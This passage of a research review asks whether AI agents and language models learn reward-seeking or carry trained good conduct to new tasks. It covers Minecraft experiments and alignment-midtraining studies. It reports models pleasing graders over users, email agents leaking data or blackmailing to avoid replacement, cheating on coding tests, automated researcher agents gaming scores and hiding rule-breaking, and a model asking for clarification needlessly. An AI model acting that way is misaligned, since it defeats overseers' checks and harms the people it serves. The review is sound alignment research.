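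A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose an agent trains for 10,000 episodes, spread evenly over its environments. One strategy works in a single environment and another works in all of them. Training can strengthen the second strategy in every episode, but the first only when its own environment comes up:

| Number of environments | Chances to strengthen the narrow strategy | Chances to strengthen the general strategy |
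|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

Varied levels discourage memorising because the route through one CoinRun level helps only in that level, while jumping over obstacles helps in nearly all of them. Most general strategies are ones that designers want, such as looking around or following the instruction. But every training environment also rewards the agent, so "work out what earns reward here and do it" is a general strategy too. In training, an agent that uses this strategy can behave exactly like one that wants to do the task.

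Turner's plan for a diamond-loving AI depends on similar reasoning, because every task ends with a diamond. But every task also ends with a reward, so training would have just as many chances to strengthen a desire for reward. Adding more kinds of task would separate the two desires only if getting the diamond and getting the reward required different actions, and even then RL can't penalise an agent for choosing the reward.

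An agent can seek reward in this sense only if it has some idea of how its work is scored. VPT and the CoinRun agent receive only the screen image, so they probably have no such idea. A language model can read a task description and guess what its grader (the program or model that scores its answers) will accept, so the best evidence comes from language models.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one RL run that had no safety training. A good answer normally satisfies both the grader and the user, so it can't show which of them the model is trying to satisfy. The researchers therefore taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers preferred another. Versions from later in the run more often did what they had been taught the grader preferred.

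This is evidence that RL can make a model more inclined to please its grader, at least in the run studied. The versions differed in how long they had trained, not in how many kinds of environment they had trained on, so the comparison doesn't test whether variety is the cause. A direct test would train copies of one model on few or many environments with the same computing power, then teach each copy the same conflicting beliefs. If the copies trained on more environments were better at new tasks and also sided with the grader more often, variety would have narrowed the gap in skill but made their goals worse.

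## Does good conduct taught in training carry over to new tasks?

A Minecraft agent that needs wood might take it from somebody's house because the house is closer than the forest. Nothing in the game forbids this, and a reward for logs is the same wherever the logs came from. People who play together mostly respect unwritten limits on this kind of behavior, so an agent that joins them needs good conduct as well as skill.

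### Tasks that people judge

The MineRL BASALT competitions set Minecraft tasks that are easy to describe in words but hard to turn into a reward. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) made them into a fixed benchmark. In its four main tasks, which have no reward function, the agent has to find a cave; make a waterfall and photograph it; build a pen next to a village house and get a pair of animals into it; or build a new house in a village. The new house must match the style of its neighbours, and the agent mustn't damage the village.

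BASALT uses human judges because a program can't easily tell whether, for example, a house suits its street. The judges watch videos of two players attempting the same task and choose the better player. They also answer narrower questions, such as which player seemed more human. A rating system called TrueSkill, which works much like chess ratings, turns these choices into scores. The researchers collected 3,049 comparisons of 17 players, including the 13 best teams from the 2022 competition and two of the researchers.

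| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Two human experts | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp, the best agent | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, the runner-up | 0.13 |
| Behavioural cloning baseline | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

The best agent, GoUp, scored about 2.1 points above random actions but 1.4 points below the weaker human player. It relied on people to split each task into steps. It made waterfalls at a rate closer to the human players' but chose worse places for them and took worse pictures, differences that a simple count of waterfalls would not have shown.

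These agents date from 2022, and their low scores probably reflect a lack of skill more than bad conduct, though the two are hard to separate. Milani and colleagues expect a random agent to do badly on every question except the one about causing the least harm, presumably because an agent that achieves nothing rarely breaks anything. A low rate of damage therefore suggests good conduct only if the agent also finishes the house.

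BASALT also comes with 361 hours of human demonstrations, 85 of which show people building village houses. An agent that leaves the village intact may be copying players who did the same. So the benchmark can show whether an agent learns conduct from examples, but not whether conduct learned elsewhere carries over to Minecraft.

### Sparing the tree house

In an online discussion about AI safety, Yonatan Cale proposed a test of whether good conduct taught in training carries over to new tasks. Language models playing Minecraft had made mistakes when players asked for help. When a player asked for wood, one model chopped down the player's wooden tree house. When a player asked for help staying safe, a model tried to wall the player in. Unlike chess, Minecraft has no clear winner, so an agent can carry out a request expertly and still do something the player hates.

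Cale would start with a model whose conduct had been trained outside Minecraft, for example by RL from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between answers supply the reward. The model would then learn the game from results a program can check, such as filling a chest with gold, killing the dragon or gathering 100 villagers in one area. It would get no feedback on whether a house was pleasant or other players were having fun. People would then play alongside it and see whether asking for gold got them gold or wrecked the server. If the trainers had penalised it for cutting down tree houses, it would have learned that norm in the game, so sparing one would not show that its earlier training had carried over.

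Cale also raised the main objection, that Minecraft isn't really outside a language model's training distribution. The training data may include many complaints about players who destroy other people's buildings, just as SIMA 2's could include web text about zombies. A model that spares the tree house may therefore be reproducing a Minecraft norm instead of applying a general concern for what people want. One participant replied that a failure would still be informative, because a model that breaks norms found in its training data would probably do worse with unfamiliar ones. Cale preferred finding a way to generate games at a chosen distance from the training data, as long as people still had clear moral intuitions about them.

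Other participants pointed out that a model has learned Minecraft is a game, where pranks are sometimes acceptable, and that many of these agents can act on things they can't see. An agent with a ready-made command for mining wood can use it without first finding or looking at the wood, so it could demolish a tree house without detecting it. It was also unclear whether VPT had recognized the villager it attacked. Cale's test would therefore need agents that have the same view of the game as players.

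### The Diamond Maximizer

Michael Andrzejewski ran a simpler Minecraft experiment, described in *Detecting AI Agent Failure Modes in Simulations*. He prompted a language model that it was an all-powerful god named "Diamond Maximizer" and should fill an area of 100 by 100 by 320 blocks with diamonds, leaving everything outside the area alone. The model typed game commands instead of pressing keys. One command can fill at most 32,768 blocks, so the job takes about a hundred commands at minimum.

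The agent first tried many kinds of command, some of which affected things outside the boundary or crashed the game. After Andrzejewski told it to use only the fill command, it placed diamond blocks for the first 5 to 10 actions. Around the 14th action, it began placing diamond ore, and by the 22nd it was placing gold ore. Over the next 20 actions, it seemed to switch to building a castle out of gold, glass and other blocks, even though the original goal was still at the top of its prompt.

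None of the five attempts succeeded. He then had a second model, with no memory of earlier checks, look at the agent's actions from time to time and restate the goal if the agent had strayed. All five attempts with this system succeeded. He thinks the agent drifts because it reads its own recent actions before choosing the next one, so one unusual choice, such as ore instead of blocks, makes similar choices more likely. He didn't test this explanation directly, but it resembles the way errors compound in a cloned policy.

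The trials are weak evidence of what training had instilled, because the prompt supplied both the goal and the boundary. An agent that stays inside the boundary may only be following an instruction, and the same model might destroy a village if the prompt didn't mention the boundary. The drift can't have come from new learning either, since the model's parameters stayed fixed during each run. The five successes show that reminders helped these models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finish the task.

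Researchers could test the effect of training by leaving the boundary out of the prompt, putting another player's house in the area, and comparing two copies of a model that had received different training in conduct. Several research teams ran similar comparisons in 2026, but their language models answered questions and handled email instead of playing Minecraft.

### Midtraining on documents about AI

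A language model's training usually starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word of a vast amount of text. In midtraining, the model still predicts the next word, but on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of documents. Post-training then turns it into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning and RL. VPT's extra training on the opening minutes of Minecraft games came at a similar point to midtraining, after broad imitation and before RL.

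Alignment midtraining trains a model on documents about how AI systems behave or should behave. The documents look like articles, stories or forum threads rather than conversations with an assistant. Developers hope they change how the model predicts an AI will behave, so that later training on a few examples of good conduct carries over to situations the examples don't cover.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and for some of them added synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the text. One set of documents showed AIs behaving well when tempted, and another showed them giving in. The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions, each with one good and one bad course of action. On questions related to the documents, models trained without them chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with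 9% for models trained on the good examples and 51% for those trained on the bad ones. The good examples helped almost as much on questions that no document had covered, lowering the rate from 40% to 6%.

The difference persisted after post-training, much as the maze agents' first goals persisted after training on a second goal. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest answers, the rates were 9% and 34%. Adding the documents only in midtraining gave most of the benefit. But the models were too weak to work as agents, and their post-training didn't include reinforcement learning for reasoning.

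### A larger model and more distant tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers midtrained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs. A third copy skipped midtraining. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it couldn't hide or amplify the effect of the documents.

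On the questions from Tice and colleagues' study, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. They were smaller still on the questions slightly further from the documents. The harm from the bad documents also tended to fade as reasoning training went on.

The next tests used chats, some based on real ChatGPT conversations. On most of these, it made little difference whether a copy had been trained on documents about good AIs or bad ones. The copy trained on documents about bad AIs did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both copies matched or beat the one with no extra documents. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of misbehaviour may make the subject more salient to a model, whether the AIs in the documents behave well or badly.

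In the agentic tests, the three copies of the model had chances to break rules secretly or to cheat on coding problems that had no honest solution. Their average results across these tests didn't differ significantly. The researchers call the results preliminary and note that they tried only one kind of document, and perhaps too few documents.

### Documents that explain the reasons

Two months later, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, reported much better results in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. In model spec midtraining (MSM), the developer first trains the model on many synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons for it, and then on conversations that show the behaviour.

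The first demonstration of the method used example conversations in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These choices could reflect a preference for either affordable things or American things. One copy of a small model was trained on documents that explained the choices by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by American values. Both copies were then trained on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

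As in CoinRun, the training examples fit two different goals. Moving the coin changes the examples, whereas MSM keeps them the same and is meant to change which explanation is easiest for the model to learn.

In a more serious test, the model worked as a company's email agent and learned that the company might replace it. It could try to prevent this by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The example conversations were all single exchanges without tools, so they contained nothing like this situation. The table shows how often two models with 32 billion parameters took a harmful action.

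| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations that include the assistant's reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| MSM, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to this result. With MSM, the models also needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach the same level. But when Qwen3 trained on up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, it did about as well without MSM. Both versions almost stopped misbehaving, so the test was too easy to show whether MSM still helped.

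Li and colleagues also compared specs that shared five rules. A spec with only the rules led some models to reinterpret their safety policies to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases. Adding detailed subrules cut this to 12%, and adding explanations of the rules cut it to 2%. Both additions also reduced the overall rate of harmful actions.

### Do the two studies conflict?

OpenAI found almost no benefit in agentic tests, while Li and colleagues found a large one. But the studies differ in nearly every way that could affect the result.

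| | OpenAI | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Size of o4-mini | Two models with 32 billion parameters |
| Documents | Fictional AIs choosing well or badly | The model's own spec and the reasons for it |
| Examples of good conduct afterwards | None | Single-exchange conversations |
| RL afterwards | On mathematics, coding and reasoning | None |
| Agentic tests | Secret rule-breaking and impossible coding problems | An email agent that the company may replace |

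OpenAI's models were never trained on conversations that showed good conduct, and this may be enough to explain the difference, because MSM worked well only in combination with such conversations. MSM's documents were also closer in subject to the test. The spec discussed how fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement, and the test put the model in that position. None of OpenAI's documents prepared a model so directly for an impossible coding problem.

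The results do agree on blackmail. In an OpenAI scenario like those in Anthropic's research, the copy trained on text about good AIs did better than the other two. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training a Claude model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's equivalent of a spec) and stories about admirable AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and the only later training was on ordinary chats.

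Kutasov and colleagues also found that gains from the documents survived RL. But their RL rewarded the model for being harmless, so it encouraged the same behavior as the documents, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. None of these studies ran the experiment that would settle the question, which is to train a model on MSM's documents and conversations and then put it through OpenAI's kind of reasoning training.

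### When a few examples point the other way

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, came closest to finding where the method fails. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. One set of documents described AIs that follow a charter of fair rules, and another described AIs that choose the cheapest crew. The models then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the fairest crew was also the cheapest. In tests where the fairest crew was not the cheapest, a model first trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and one first trained on the other set chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

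The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that showed the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. The 164 assignments were a tiny amount of data compared with the 190 million tokens of documents the model had read, but they held all the evidence in the assignments about which motive was right, because the other 98% fit both. A similarly small change corrected a wrong goal in CoinRun, where the coin was moved in a similar share of levels, but here it removed a goal that the developers wanted.

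Documents also helped less with rules that the later examples never showed. The models trained on examples of five of the charter's rules but not the other two. The largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, followed those two rules 53% of the time if it had trained on documents about them and 19% if it hadn't. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank further when the team removed worked examples of the two rules from the documents and left only descriptions.

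RL weakened the effect as well. After supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous assignments, reading about the charter made one model 34 percentage points more likely to follow it. After RL on the same kind of task, without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points. Versions that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Most of these results come from a single training run in one simple invented world. However, Baines and colleagues saw a similar failure in a made-up programming language, where models followed the rules missing from the examples less and less as fine-tuning went on.

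Asking a model about its values may not reveal such failures. The charter model that had switched to choosing cheap crews still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the one that hadn't. Similarly, when Google DeepMind applied Li and colleagues' approach to Gemini 3 Flash, its early midtrained models could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. After many weeks of failed attempts, the team improved results on most of its four tests in unfamiliar settings. Fine-tuning on example chats was easier and improved results on all four.

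Conduct can also carry over too widely. In one early attempt, Google DeepMind trained the model on chats in which the assistant asked for clarification when a request was vague. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but the model learned from them to ask in every situation. Script2Play's habit of running forward in the dodging game had a similar cause.

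### Training on conduct directly

Developers can also train conduct without midtraining, and in some cases that conduct carried over well. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in scenarios that closely resembled their tests. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the responses so that the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

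A later experiment used training data much less like the tests. In these chats, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, whereas in the tests the model faced the dilemma itself and had to act. Training on three million tokens of these chats worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests, and it improved conduct more in a separate, broader assessment. Anthropic's released models are consistent with this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

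Good conduct taught through reinforcement learning (RL) can carry over to new tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's RL data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary RL on 44 of 53 separately designed tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The difference was statistically significant for 30 of the improvements and for three of the declines. In another run, all the added conversations were about health, yet the model also cheated less on coding tasks and deceived less.

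This is better evidence of transfer than higher scores on the trained traits, because health advice and coding have little in common on the surface. But RL can also make a model more inclined to please its grader, so good conduct on a test might partly reflect a guess about what the grader will reward. OpenAI raises a related concern that midtraining on documents about AI safety might make a model better at noticing tests instead of better behaved.

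### Methods found by automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that improve conduct. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten failures one at a time, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and leaking private information. They proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour and received a score, then repeated the process for up to 48 hours in total.

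The score combined three to five benchmarks for the same failure. For each benchmark, where 1 is a perfect result,

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which is lower when progress is uneven. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is only 43%. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its success is measured. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

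The gains carried over in three further tests. For every failure, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains also held up in Petri audits, in which another AI tries to draw out bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

The unseen benchmark and the audits test whether a trained model's conduct carries over to new situations. For the larger models, the researchers ran the training again, so that test shows instead that the training method works on another model. The audits are the cleanest evidence, because Chen and colleagues had already used the unseen benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit. Even in the audits, though, the auditor was looking for the failure that the method had targeted. A model trained not to deceive was more honest in new conversations,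 but that doesn't show whether it would also respect people's privacy.

The automated researchers' own conduct needed supervision. The team detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the benchmarks, and some hid steps that broke the rules.
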